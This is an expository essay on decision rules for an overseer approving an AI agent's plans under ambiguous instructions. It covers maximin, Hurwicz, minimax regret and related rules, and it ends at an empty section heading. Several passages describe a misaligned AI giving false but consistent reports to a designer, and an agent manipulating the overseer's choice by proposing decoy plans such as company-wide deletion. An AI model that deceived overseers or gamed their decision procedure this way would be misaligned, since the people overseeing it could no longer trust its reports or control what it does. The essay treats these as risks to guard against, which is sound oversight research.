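The combination of CVaR and a credal set was tested on a simulated car whose planner had to choose a route using a fixed set of past observations. The short route crossed three hazardous squares and ended in a crash on about 27 per cent of drives, but its average reward was still higher than that of the long detour. A planner that maximised the average under its best estimates always took the short route. A second planner minimised CVaR under the same estimates. It also drove into the hazard when observations there were scarce, because no crash had been recorded and it estimated the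 chance of one as zero. The planner that combined CVaR with a credal set never crashed.

The experiment did not include a planner with a credal set and no CVaR, but the first planner indicates how one would behave with plentiful data. As data accumulate, the credal set shrinks towards the best estimate and Γ-maximin comes to agree with averaging. The planner would then take the short route, which has the better average, and accept its 27 per cent risk because that risk was well established.

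Guarding against bad luck also reduces accuracy. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, the true chances of two outcomes are 80 and 20 per cent, but the forecast that minimises the excess loss is about 61 and 39. In their tests on medical images, however, the combined rule matched or beat the rival methods on CVaR at every level of image corruption. Its average performance was slightly worse than theirs when corruption was mild and better when corruption was severe. Those tests measured image classification errors, which are much easier to score than an agent's misreading of its instructions.

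### The argument for certifying the worst case

The case for approving agents based on their worst-case guarantees has three premises: the true reading is in the set, nobody can justify probabilities for the readings, and failures are much worse than missed gains. If all three hold, the argument goes, the overseer should approve the plan with the highest guarantee, since that is the most anyone can promise the manager.

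The first premise fails whenever the list omits what the speaker meant. With only readings 1 and 2 listed, compressing has the highest guarantee, at 60, but its value is 0 if the files are under legal hold. If the agent had proposed only deleting and archiving, the overseer would have approved deletion with a guarantee of 30, and the result under legal hold would have been −80.

As for the second premise, an overseer can lack a single justified distribution and still have no reason to use maximin. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived Γ-maximin from conditions on a person's preferences. Applied to an overseer who ranks plans, the conditions are roughly these:

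- The overseer can compare any two plans, and the comparisons never run in a circle (completeness and transitivity).
- Small changes to a plan do not make its rank jump (continuity).
- A plan that is at least as good under every reading ranks at least as high (monotonicity).
- If two plans are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).
- Mixing each of two plans with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (certainty-independence).
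- The overseer is not indifferent between all plans (non-degeneracy).

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks plans as if comparing their lowest expected values over a closed convex set of probability distributions, and those preferences determine the set uniquely.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Someone may be indifferent between betting on blue and betting on yellow, since either colour might be missing from the urn. If they toss a coin to choose the colour, their chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the urn contains, so they have a good reason to prefer the toss. Expected utility theory rules out that preference, because its independence condition requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure outcome,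 which cannot offset an unknown the way a bet on yellow offsets a bet on blue.

Their theorem shows how an overseer can use a credal set, but not how to choose one. An overseer can satisfy its conditions whether the set reflects good information or only nervousness. Maximin is the special case in which the set contains every distribution, so an overseer who can rule out even a few is no longer in that case. The completeness condition is also open to dispute. Rules that only produce shortlists drop it, because they can leave two plans unranked.

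Another defence of the worst-case rule treats the decision as a game. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* analyses a game in which a bookmaker picks a distribution from the set before the agent moves, and finds that equilibrium play leads to that rule. This is a good argument for caution against an opponent, but the office manager and the legal department did not choose their intentions in order to make the agent's plan fail.

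The third premise, that failures are much worse than forgone gains, is plausible for deletion, since nobody can recover destroyed evidence. However, it does not justify rejecting compressing, as maximin does. Compressing has a worst score of 0, the same as doing nothing, so by the overseer's own figures it never amounts to a failure. Maximin still rejects it to gain 10 points under reading 3, and would do so even if compressing scored 7,000 under reading 1. The premise supports a minimum acceptable score. If the overseer forbids any plan that scores below 0 under at least one reading, deleting and archiving are ruled out and compressing remains available. Maximin goes further by making the worst score as high as possible, however many points are lost under other readings.

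### Hurwicz's compromise

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that also gives credit for a plan's best case. The overseer chooses an optimism weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each plan by

H(x) = α × max u(x, r) + (1 − α) × min u(x, r)

With α at 0 this is maximin, and with α at 1 it is maximax, which considers only the best case. On the shared drive, the choice moves through four plans as optimism rises:

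| Plan | Worst case | Best case | Score | Range of α in which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Remove duplicates | 10 | 10 | 10 | below 1/7 |
| Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 5 | 20 | 5 + 15α | none |
| Compress old projects | 0 | 70 | 70α | 1/7 to 0.6 |
| Archive old projects | −30 | 90 | 120α − 30 | 0.6 to 5/6 |
| Delete unopened files | −80 | 100 | 180α − 80 | above 5/6 |

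The switching points depend on how much each step adds to the best case and takes from the worst. Moving from removing duplicates to compressing adds 60 points to the best case and takes 10 from the worst, so slight optimism is enough to justify it. Moving from compressing to archiving adds 20 and takes 30. Moving from archiving to deleting adds 10 and takes 50, so only a strong optimist would do it.

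Hurwicz's rule ignores every score between a plan's best and worst. Archiving scores 20 under reading 1, and raising that to 89 would leave its Hurwicz score unchanged. The weight α also cannot be the probability of any reading, because different plans have their best cases under different readings. At α = 0.7, the rule evaluates archiving as though reading 2 had a probability of 0.7 and deleting as though reading 1 did, but the two readings cannot both have that probability. So α expresses an attitude, and two overseers with the same evidence can defend different values. Applying the formula to the ranges of expected values from the narrowed credal set uses more evidence, but the choice still depends on α. Compressing then wins up to about α = 0.59, and deleting wins above that.

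### An AI that may be hostile

The weight on the worst case has a clearer meaning when the doubt is about the AI's own aims. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer deciding how much information to give an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one does as much harm as it can while keeping its report consistent with what the designer already knows. The weight on the worst case can be interpreted as the probability that the AI is misaligned, although the model also assumes that the unknown facts are as unfavourable as possible in the worst case and as favourable as possible in the best.

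In the main example, a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients and fails for the rest. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who does not, and gets 0 for leaving a patient alone. Without help, the best policy is to treat nobody. The designer then gives the AI a yes-or-no attribute of each patient that also divides the population 40 to 60, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

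In the best case, the attribute picks out exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the designer's records. The designer treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, so the payoff is −0.6.

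The designer can limit the damage by supplying an attribute that singles out a smaller group, of just under 20 per cent. To get everyone else treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need it, which would exceed the known total of 40 per cent. It can therefore influence the treatment of fewer than one patient in five. This gives the designer three main options, and the best one depends on the weight on the worst case:

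| Option | What the AI learns about each patient | Worst case | Best case | Best when the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Hedge | membership of a group of just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Trust | which side of the 40/60 split | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |

Joining these points gives what Fudenberg and Liang call the efficient frontier, the set of worst-case and best-case payoff pairs that no other choice improves on. Moving from distrust to hedge lowers the worst-case payoff by one point for each point it adds to the best case. Moving from hedge to trust lowers it by two points for each point gained, because the AI now has a second way to lie. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the AI doesn't have that second way to lie, and the frontier is a single straight line. A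 designer then gives the AI nothing if they put more than half the weight on the worst case, and trusts it fully if they put less than half.

With several groups of patients, a designer who becomes more pessimistic hedges first in the groups where the share needing treatment is furthest from 50 per cent. If 65 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another need treatment, the designer hedges in the first group before the second, using attributes that separate out 30 per cent of patients in the first and 4 per cent in the second. Once every such group is hedged, a designer who becomes still more pessimistic stops relying on the AI in all of them at once.

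An overseer can cap the damage an AI does by limiting its scope, without understanding its motives. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10 per cent, the designer need only supply attributes that separate out no more than 10 per cent. The equivalent on a shared drive would be to give the agent write access to one folder.

Fudenberg and Liang's designer knows exactly what counts as success but doubts that the AI wants it, whereas the office manager's agent is willing to help but nobody is sure what counts as success. Their designer withholds some information because more information makes a hostile AI more dangerous. A willing agent that doesn't know about the legal hold is dangerous because it lacks information, so withholding more would make things worse. A hostile AI also adapts its lies to the safeguards it meets, while the manager's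 intention doesn't change to defeat the plan. A worst-case assumption is therefore fairly accurate for the hostile AI but only a precaution for the manager. An overseer who has both doubts needs to assess them separately, because a single optimism weight would hide which doubt caused a refusal.

### When every plan looks disastrous

The obvious way to protect the first premise is to add more readings, but adding a reading can lower a plan's guarantee and never raise it. Critics of worst-case rules object that a set wide enough to be safe will include, for every plan, a reading under which that plan is catastrophic, so maximin can only choose among catastrophes. This difficulty doesn't appear in the shared-drive table because doing nothing is scored at 0 under every reading, which in effect treats inaction as harmless.

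Suppose the overseer drops that convention and adds a fourth reading, in which the manager wrote because the drive will fill up tonight and stop the payroll, and only deletion frees enough space in time. Under this reading, deleting scores 50 and every other plan, including doing nothing, scores −100. Deletion now has the highest guaranteed score, −80. The overseer added the reading out of caution, but maximin now selects the one plan that destroys possible evidence, and would do so however unlikely the payroll reading was.

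Γ-maximin does better as long as the overseer can set a low upper limit on the new reading's probability. If that limit is 1 per cent and the other limits stay the same, compressing still ranks first, with a lowest expected value of 55.4. But if the overseer can't justify a limit below about 11 per cent, Γ-maximin also switches to deletion. Evidence about probabilities is scarcest for far-fetched readings, so the overseer may be unable to justify a low enough limit, in which case the objection applies to Γ-maximin too.

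A defender of worst-case reasoning can reply that a bleak ranking correctly reflects how little is known, and that the feeling that some plan must be acceptable is not evidence about what the manager meant. Infra-Bayesians, who build a theory of learning on worst-case expected values, can also reply that a plan should be judged against the best achievable guarantee. Neither reply makes the chosen plan less harmful. An overseer who finds that every guarantee is terrible has reason to look for another plan before approving the least bad one. For example, moving the unopened files to a spare disk would free the space tonight and keep the evidence.

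### A rule that advises against its own use

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, raise a more abstract objection to Γ-maximin. They ask what happens when someone uses a decision rule to choose a standing policy for decisions they have yet to face. Their example uses Ellsberg's urn, with black in place of blue. With equal probability, a person will face either a choice between bets A and B or a choice between bets C and D:

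| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| B | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| C | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| D | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Γ-maximin ranks A above B and D above C. Suppose the person must instead choose a policy before knowing which pair they will be offered. Whatever colour comes up, choosing A and D is worth an average of £5, and choosing B and C is worth an average of £6. The policy of following Γ-maximin on each pair therefore has a lower minimum expected value than the opposite policy, so Γ-maximin ranks it lower. Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that Γ-maximin cannot be the correct theory of rational choice. If it were, following it would be irrational by the correct standard, but following the correct theory can't be irrational.

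A defender could say that the rule is meant only for individual decisions. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its proponents present it as a general theory, and that any choice between policies has the same structure as some ordinary choice between bets. A defender could also say that the example is contrived because it depends on an exact 50 per cent chance of each pair. Their more general result covers a wide range of possible decisions in which exact ties almost never arise. Under those conditions, any policy that Γ-maximin permits amounts to maximising expected value under a single distribution from the credal set. But this result still requires exact probabilities for which decisions will come up, and an overseer who can't assign probabilities to the readings may not be able to assign them to future requests either.

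Maximality and E-admissibility do better on this test, because each criterion permits at least some of the policies that follow it. But they often rule out a policy of choosing at random from the shortlist, so an overseer should not let an agent choose this way by default.

Plain maximin passes the test trivially, because every decision rule has the same worst case. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, an earlier draft by one of the three, notes that a person might face a decision in which every option yields the lowest possible value, whichever rule they use. Maximin therefore ranks no rule above itself. Maximin can also lead someone to turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain, as Γ-maximin can, but Pettigrew does not think this refutes it, since a rule that does badly on one pair of decisions might do well on others.

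Worst-case rules can also permit a strategy at the start of a task but rule it out partway through. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees (2012)* gives an example with two strategies that both have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin permits either. At a later point, where that 0 can no longer occur, maximin permits only the better one. The shared drive example has the same structure. Some policies check with the legal department, remove duplicates if there is a hold, and differ only in what they do if there isn't. Each guarantees 10, even the one that removes duplicates in both cases, so maximin permits them all. Once the department reports that there is no hold, maximin requires compressing, which then guarantees 60. The conflict is sharper with Γ-maximin, which can require one strategy for the whole task and a different one when applied again in the middle.

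The overseer can avoid much of this trouble by approving one policy for a whole run of requests, as with the pair of bets that guaranteed a gain. Suppose a company has a hundred drives like this one, and the legal department knows that at most ten are under hold but not which ones. If the overseer applies maximin to each drive separately, the agent removes duplicates on every drive, which guarantees a total of 1,000 points. If the overseer applies maximin once to the whole set, the agent compresses every drive. This guarantees 5,400 points, because at least ninety drives are free of a hold and compressing scores at least 60 on each of them.

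## Regret and what it depends on

Maximin secured 10 points under every reading of the shared-drive instruction, at the price of up to 90 points that another plan would have earned. An overseer who cares about that price can choose the plan that keeps it as low as possible. Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan under a given reading. With u(x, r) again standing for the value of plan x under reading r:

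regret(x, r) = max u(y, r) − u(x, r), taking the maximum over all available plans y

minimax regret: choose the x with the lowest max regret(x, r), taking the maximum over all readings r

The best scores on the shared drive are 100 under reading 1, 90 under reading 2 and 10 under reading 3. Subtracting each plan's scores from these gives the regrets:

| Plan | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Largest regret |
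|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Remove duplicates | 90 | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 80 | 70 | 5 | 80 |
| Compress old projects | 30 | 30 | 10 | **30** |
| Delete unopened files | 0 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Archive old projects | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

Compressing is the minimax regret choice because it never scores more than 30 points below the best available action. Removing duplicates and deleting both have a maximum regret of 90, the first because it forgoes a large gain under reading 1 and the second because it does serious harm under reading 3.

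Manski explains that under maximin, plans are compared by their worst possible outcome, while under minimax regret they are compared by their worst outcome relative to the best achievable in the same state. He notes in an earlier paper, *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), that the two rules agree when the best achievable value is the same in every state, since each regret is then a constant minus the plan's value. In the shared drive case, the best achievable values differ widely between readings. Little is achievable under reading 3, so most of the lowest scores are in that column, but the harmless plans there have similar scores.

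Minimax regret protects the overseer from readings under which every plan scores badly. Suppose that, under a fourth reading, the manager wanted the agent to buy more storage, which it cannot do. Every plan scores −100 under this reading except emptying the bins, which scores −99. Maximin now selects emptying the bins because its worst score is one point higher than that of any other plan. Minimax regret still selects compressing, whose regret under the new reading is 1. However, minimax regret does not protect the overseer from a far-fetched reading under which the plans' scores differ widely. Under the payroll reading, deleting scored 50 and every other plan scored −100, so the other plans all have a regret of 150 and minimax regret switches to deleting, as maximin did.

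Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would have given 0.325, so minimax regret avoided most of the extra cost of the worst-case rule. However, these problems contained no rare disasters, which are the usual reason for wanting a worst-case rule.

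Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because someone following it may act as though completely ignorant, however much relevant data they could have. According to Sadler's *Minimax and the value of information* (2015), Savage repeated the objection in his 1954 book and suggested minimax regret instead, but Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. The shared drive example supports both objections. An overseer using maximin would not give up even one point to learn exactly what the manager meant, because the guarantee would fall from 10 to 9. One using minimax regret would give up almost 30 points. But neither would give up any points for the legal department's answer alone, because compressing has its largest regret under readings 1 and 2, which that answer does not distinguish.

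### When success is possible under every reading

The strongest result in favour of minimax regret comes from a paper on training agents, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). The result applies to tasks in which every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. Suppose that scores within each class differ by less than the gap between the lowest success score and the highest failure score. Then, if some plan succeeds under every reading where any plan does, minimax regret picks such a plan.

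x* succeeds wherever success is possible, so it and the best plan either both succeed or both fail. In either case they differ by less than g, so the largest regret of x* is below g. Any plan that fails where another succeeds has a regret of at least g, so it cannot minimise the largest regret.

Maximin can choose a policy that never succeeds, even when another policy sometimes would. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Only the 100 counts as a success, but maximin picks the first policy because its worst score is higher. Averaging can also reject a policy that always succeeds. In a second example, one policy scores 75 in all five environments and always succeeds, while each of five rivals averages 80 across them but cannot ensure success. Whatever probabilities the environments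 have, at least one rival has a higher expected score. Whether this counts against averaging depends on what the scores measure. The gamble is reasonable if they measure how much people value the outcomes, but if success is what matters, the scores should have reflected that.

The shared drive example does not meet the theorem's conditions. If a score of 10 counts as success, removing duplicates succeeds under every reading. But emptying the bins fails with a score of 5, so the gap between failure and success is only 5 points, while successful scores range from 10 to 100. Minimax regret therefore picks compressing, which fails under reading 3. An overseer who wants the theorem's guarantee needs scores in which the gap between failure and success is larger than any difference between successful scores.

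The theorem also doesn't cover cases where each plan fails under some reading that another plan could satisfy. Suppose there are ten readings. Plan P scores 100 under the first nine and 0 under the tenth, while plan Q scores 0 under the first nine and 110 under the tenth. P's largest regret is 110 and Q's is 100. Minimax regret compares only these largest regrets, so it picks Q, even though Q fails under nine of the ten readings.

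### Plans that nobody picks

Regret depends on the list of plans, called the menu. Suppose the agent adds a seventh plan, which is to copy every file to sealed storage. The copying fills the drive further and costs money, so it scores −50 under readings 1 and 2, but under a legal hold it is exactly what a court would want and scores 120. The best score under reading 3 rises from 10 to 120, and the largest regrets become:

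| Plan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 120 |
| Remove duplicates | 90 | **110** |
| Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 80 | 115 |
| Compress old projects | **30** | 120 |
| Delete unopened files | 90 | 200 |
| Archive old projects | 80 | 150 |
| Copy every file to sealed storage | – | 150 |

The choice changes from compressing to removing duplicates, although neither plan's scores have changed and the agent will not use the sealed storage. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option nobody picks should not change the choice among the rest. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954.

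Adding an option can also lead to a riskier choice. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering cupcakes and may have broken one or ten of them. Carrying on earns 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back earns 0 in either case. Stopping to check earns 5,001 if one is broken and loses 4,999 if ten are. Checking has the lowest maximum regret, at 4,999. If the robot is given another option that would earn or lose twice as much as carrying on, the maximum regret of checking rises to 14,999 while that of carrying on stays at 10,000, so the robot carries on.

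Anderson and Zachary proved that this weakness is general: any option that is the single best one in some scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. Their concern is with firms that propose infrastructure projects to a public planner, but an agent that writes its own list of options is in a similar position. Suppose it proposes deleting unopened files from every drive in the company, which scores 190 under reading 1, −80 under reading 2 and −200 under reading 3. The overseer would never approve this. But once it is on the list, the largest regret of compressing rises to 120, while that of deleting files from the one shared drive stays at 90, so the shared-drive deletion becomes the minimax-regret choice.

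The same dependence can make pairwise comparisons run in a circle, as Anderson and Zachary also show with an example. This happens in the shared drive case. If the agent may only empty the bins or delete, the largest regrets are 80 and 85 respectively, so emptying the bins wins. For deleting and archiving they are 60 and 80, so deleting wins. For archiving and emptying the bins they are 35 and 70, so archiving wins. An overseer who saw the plans two at a time could keep switching between all three indefinitely. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes formally that no single ranking can represent such choices. They require a choice function, which specifies separately what the person would pick from each menu.

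### Stoye's axioms and the case for the menu

In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye worked out which conditions on a person's choices amount to following minimax regret. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions for Γ-maximin include several of them, such as continuity, monotonicity and uncertainty aversion. Completeness and transitivity carry over too, but only within a single menu. The conditions that distinguish regret are roughly these:

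- Mixing every plan on the menu with the same extra plan, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence).
- The order of two plans with certain outcomes does not depend on the rest of the menu.
- Adding a plan that is not strictly the best under any reading changes nothing among the others.
- Exchanging the columns of two readings across the whole table changes nothing, so no reading counts as likelier than another (symmetry).

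Γ-maximin ranks plans the same way on every menu but satisfies independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome. Minimax regret satisfies independence for all mixtures, but its ranking can change with the menu. The overseer can also use Stoye's third condition to decide where to look for manipulation, because a new plan can alter the regrets only if it is strictly the best under at least one reading. Sealed storage was strictly the best under reading 3, and the company-wide deletion was under reading 1.

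In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) interprets menu dependence, where choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty they cannot reduce to one set of probabilities. Similarly, Anderson and Zachary proved that if a continuous rule based on regrets satisfies this independence condition and never rewards higher regret, it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities. An overseer who lacks such probabilities therefore cannot remove menu dependence by choosing a different regret formula of this type. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adds conditions to Stoye's framework to obtain a version that stays consistent from one stage to the next as evidence arrives.

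Defenders of minimax regret reply that a shortfall makes sense only relative to the available options. An overseer who compresses the files under a legal hold gives up 10 points before anyone thinks of sealed storage and 120 afterwards, and it is reasonable to mind the larger loss. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that Chernoff gave no argument for his condition beyond his own sense of what is reasonable, and that the economist Amartya Sen later denied that such conditions can settle the matter without regard to context. Manski asks whether violating the condition reduces welfare. He observes that the violation never leads to a dominated choice when the minimax-regret plan is unique, and concludes that it is no reason to dismiss the rule.

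This is a good defence of regret as a measure of how much the overseer could lose through ignorance, but a weaker reason to prefer removing duplicates to compressing. Sealed storage will not happen, and compressing still scores 60 points more than removing duplicates under reading 1, 50 more under reading 2 and 10 fewer under reading 3. Manski's test also does not cover an opponent who chooses which options the overseer compares. Deleting is not dominated, so an agent could manipulate the overseer into choosing it without failing the test.

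The overseer can limit the damage by applying a minimum acceptable score before computing regrets. A minimum of 0 rules out sealed storage and the company-wide deletion, along with archiving and deleting, and compressing then wins with a largest regret of 10. Some manipulation is still possible, since adding a plan that scores 0, 0 and 68 would change the choice to removing duplicates, even though the added plan would not be chosen. Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring each plan against the median option instead of the best, since one extreme proposal affects the median much less. By that measure, compressing ranks first before the agent proposes sealed storage, and afterwards it ties for first with emptying the bins. An agent could still move the median by proposing many plans, so it is safest for someone other than the agent to decide which plans are considered.

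### Regret with some probabilities

Evidence about which reading is correct makes the menu of plans matter less. Halpern and Leung define a version of the minimax regret rule for an overseer with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the readings. The overseer calculates each plan's expected regret under every distribution in the set, then chooses the plan whose highest expected regret is lowest. If the set contains only one distribution, this gives the same choice as maximizing expected value, which ranks any two plans the same way whatever else is on the menu. If it contains every distribution, the rule is ordinary minimax regret.

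On the narrowed credal set, which caps the probability of a legal hold at 0.1, the largest expected regret is 30 for compressing, 45 for deleting and 56 for archiving. Adding sealed storage raises the figure for compressing to only 39, compared with 56 for deleting and 89 for removing duplicates. Sealed storage no longer changes the choice, because the overseer now has grounds for giving little weight to the reading under which it does best.

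Halpern and Leung's own proposal multiplies each distribution's expected regret by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose someone tells the cupcake robot that the first hundred cakes are intact. That is 90 per cent likely if one cake is broken and about 35 per cent likely if ten are. Dividing both likelihoods by the larger gives weights of 1 and roughly 0.39, so the weighted regret of carrying on falls to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking. As evidence accumulates, the weights on wrong hypotheses shrink towards 0 and the rule approaches expected value. The weights also avoid the sharp cutoff that Vinding objected to in maximality, since a distribution can count partially. The result can still depend on which other options are on the menu.

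An overseer can also use regret to pick one plan from a shortlist. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) measure how far a plan's expected value can fall below that of its best rival under the same distribution. They prove that the plan with the smallest shortfall is always maximal. On the narrowed set, the shortfall is 12 for compressing, 18 for deleting and 38 for archiving. Their rule can also return a shortlist of limited size, but a longer list need not contain every plan from a shorter one. In their example, the best pair does not include the best single option.

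### Putting the readings on one scale

Using regret means comparing 30 points lost under reading 1 with 10 lost under reading 3, so a point must be worth the same under every reading. Multiplying all the scores under one reading would change the regrets. Regret still requires less comparability between readings than maximin does, because adding the same amount to every score under one reading leaves all the regrets unchanged. The overseer therefore need not decide whether a legal hold is bad news in itself.

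Suppose the legal department says that the manager has understated everything about the hold by a factor of ten:

| Plan | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 × 10 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Remove duplicates | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 20 | 20 | 50 | **20** | **80** |
| Compress old projects | 70 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
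| Delete unopened files | 100 | 30 | −800 | −800 | 900 |
| Archive old projects | 20 | 90 | −300 | −300 | 400 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both pick emptying the bins, the one undominated plan that is not best under any probabilities. Rescaling a reading cannot make it best, because any set of weights on the new scale ranks the plans the same way as some set on the old scale. Anderson and Zachary give a three-option example of the same fault. Nakharutai and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this choice, since emptying the bins is maximal. The plan is a compromise in every column, and both rules can pick a mediocre compromise when the overseer may choose only one plan outright.

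The overseer can vary the factor to see how much the disputed scale matters. Minimax regret selects compressing until the factor reaches 8, then emptying the bins, and then removing duplicates once the factor exceeds 18. Maximin switches from removing duplicates to emptying the bins at a factor of only 2. If the manager and the legal department disagree by a factor of three or four, they can leave the disagreement unresolved because it doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice.

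Much of decision theory avoids this difficulty by assumption. Halpern and Leung, for instance, apply one utility function to outcomes in every state. Their axioms fix that function up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so every entry in the table uses the same unit. When the readings are rival utility functions, each may have its own unit, and the manager hasn't said how to convert one into another.

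A common remedy is to normalise, for example by scoring the worst available plan 0 and the best 100 under each reading. Compressing then has the lowest maximum regret of the six plans, 33. Maximin now picks compressing too, as Manski's observation implies, because every reading has the same best score. But this agreement depends on assuming that all readings have equal stakes. Destroying evidence under reading 3 is treated as being as bad as doing nothing under reading 1, regardless of any warning from the legal department.

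Normalising also lets a plan affect the result even when another plan beats it under every reading. Suppose the agent proposes wiping the whole drive, which scores 50, −100 and −200 under the three readings. Deleting only the unopened files scores higher under all three, so adding the wipe doesn't change the other plans' ordinary regrets. But it widens the range of scores under readings 2 and 3, so the largest normalised regret of deleting the unopened files falls from 100 to 43, and that plan moves from joint last place to second. It is better to state the conversion between readings openly, for example by asking how many hours of staff time the manager and the lawyers would each spend to avoid a given outcome, and then to test how wrong the answers can be before the choice of plan changes.

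### Whether an overseer can approve a lottery

When the values under reading 3 are multiplied by ten, a fair coin toss between removing duplicates and compressing has expected values of 40, 35 and 50 under the three readings. Its lowest value is 35 and its largest regret is 60, while emptying the bins has a lowest value of 20 and a largest regret of 80. The minimax-regret plan may not be best under any probabilities. Allowing lotteries generally fixes this, because the minimax-regret lottery is always optimal under at least one distribution. On the original scale, a lottery would not help. If readings 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, every plan has an expected regret of at least 30, so every mixture of plans has a largest regret of at least 30.

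Halpern and Leung point out that a lottery may not be feasible, because an agent may find it difficult to randomise. A further problem for an overseer is that the figures of 35 and 60 are averages that hold only before the coin toss. Afterwards the agent either removes duplicates, with a largest regret of 90, or compresses, with a largest regret of 100. Both are worse than the 80 for emptying the bins. The averages therefore give little assurance to a manager who asks what the certificate guaranteed for their own files. The overseer also has to make sure that the agent tosses only once and does not repeat the toss until it gets the result it prefers.

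Where the work is divisible, the overseer can often get the same averages without chance. Manski's example is a planner choosing between treatments A and B for a whole population. Suppose A's success rate lies between 40 and 60 per cent and B's between 20 and 90. If everyone must have the same treatment, maximin picks A, whose lower bound is higher. Minimax regret picks B, because choosing A could cost 50 points and choosing B at most 40. If the planner may divide the population, maximin still gives everyone A, but minimax regret gives B to the fraction

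(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

where L and U are the lower and upper bounds. Here this is 50/90, or about 56 per cent, and the largest regret falls to 22 points whichever treatment turns out better.

An agent with a hundred shared drives and one ambiguous instruction could likewise compress fifty and only remove duplicates on the other fifty. This works if harm grows in proportion to the number of drives, but not if destroying a single file under legal hold is nearly as bad as destroying them all. Dividing the work then makes that harm almost certain when the bad reading is true. For a single action that nobody can undo, a sensible rule is to approve a lottery only if every plan in it would be acceptable alone. If the minimum acceptable score is 0, the lottery between removing duplicates and compressing passes, and any lottery that includes deletion fails.

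### Distance from the worst plan

Regret measures the distance from the best plan under each reading. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, propose measuring the distance from the worst one:

safety(x, r) = u(x, r) − min u(y, r), taking the minimum over all available plans y

maximin safety: choose the x with the highest min safety(x, r), taking the minimum over all readings r

On the shared drive, at the original scale, the worst scores under the three readings are 0, 0 and −80. Compressing scores at least 60 points above the worst plan under every reading, and no other plan scores more than 20 points above the worst plan under all three. The rule therefore agrees with minimax regret here.

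Gulko and Leung want to explain the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In an experiment they describe, researchers offered 106 people $6 or a good pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When the offer to another 115 people also included an ugly pen, 46 per cent took the good pen and only 2 per cent took the ugly one. Minimax regret cannot account for this, because adding an option that is never the best leaves all regrets unchanged. Maximin safety can, because it gives the good pen credit for being better than the ugly one. Maximin safety satisfies nearly all of Stoye's conditions for minimax regret. The exception is the condition on added plans. Under maximin safety, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when the added plans are never strictly the worst.

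Gulko and Leung also defend the rule as reasonable because people often need only do better than somebody else, like a hunter who has to outrun the other hunters and not the bear. That argument fits contests, but the overseer is not in one. Suppose the agent again proposes wiping the whole drive, which scores 50, −100 and −200 under the three readings. The worst scores under those readings become 0, −100 and −200. Deleting the unopened files is now at least 100 points above the worst plan under every reading, while compressing is only 70 above it under reading 1. So maximin safety would approve the deletion because the agent had also suggested something worse.

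## Training experiments with worst-case and regret objectives

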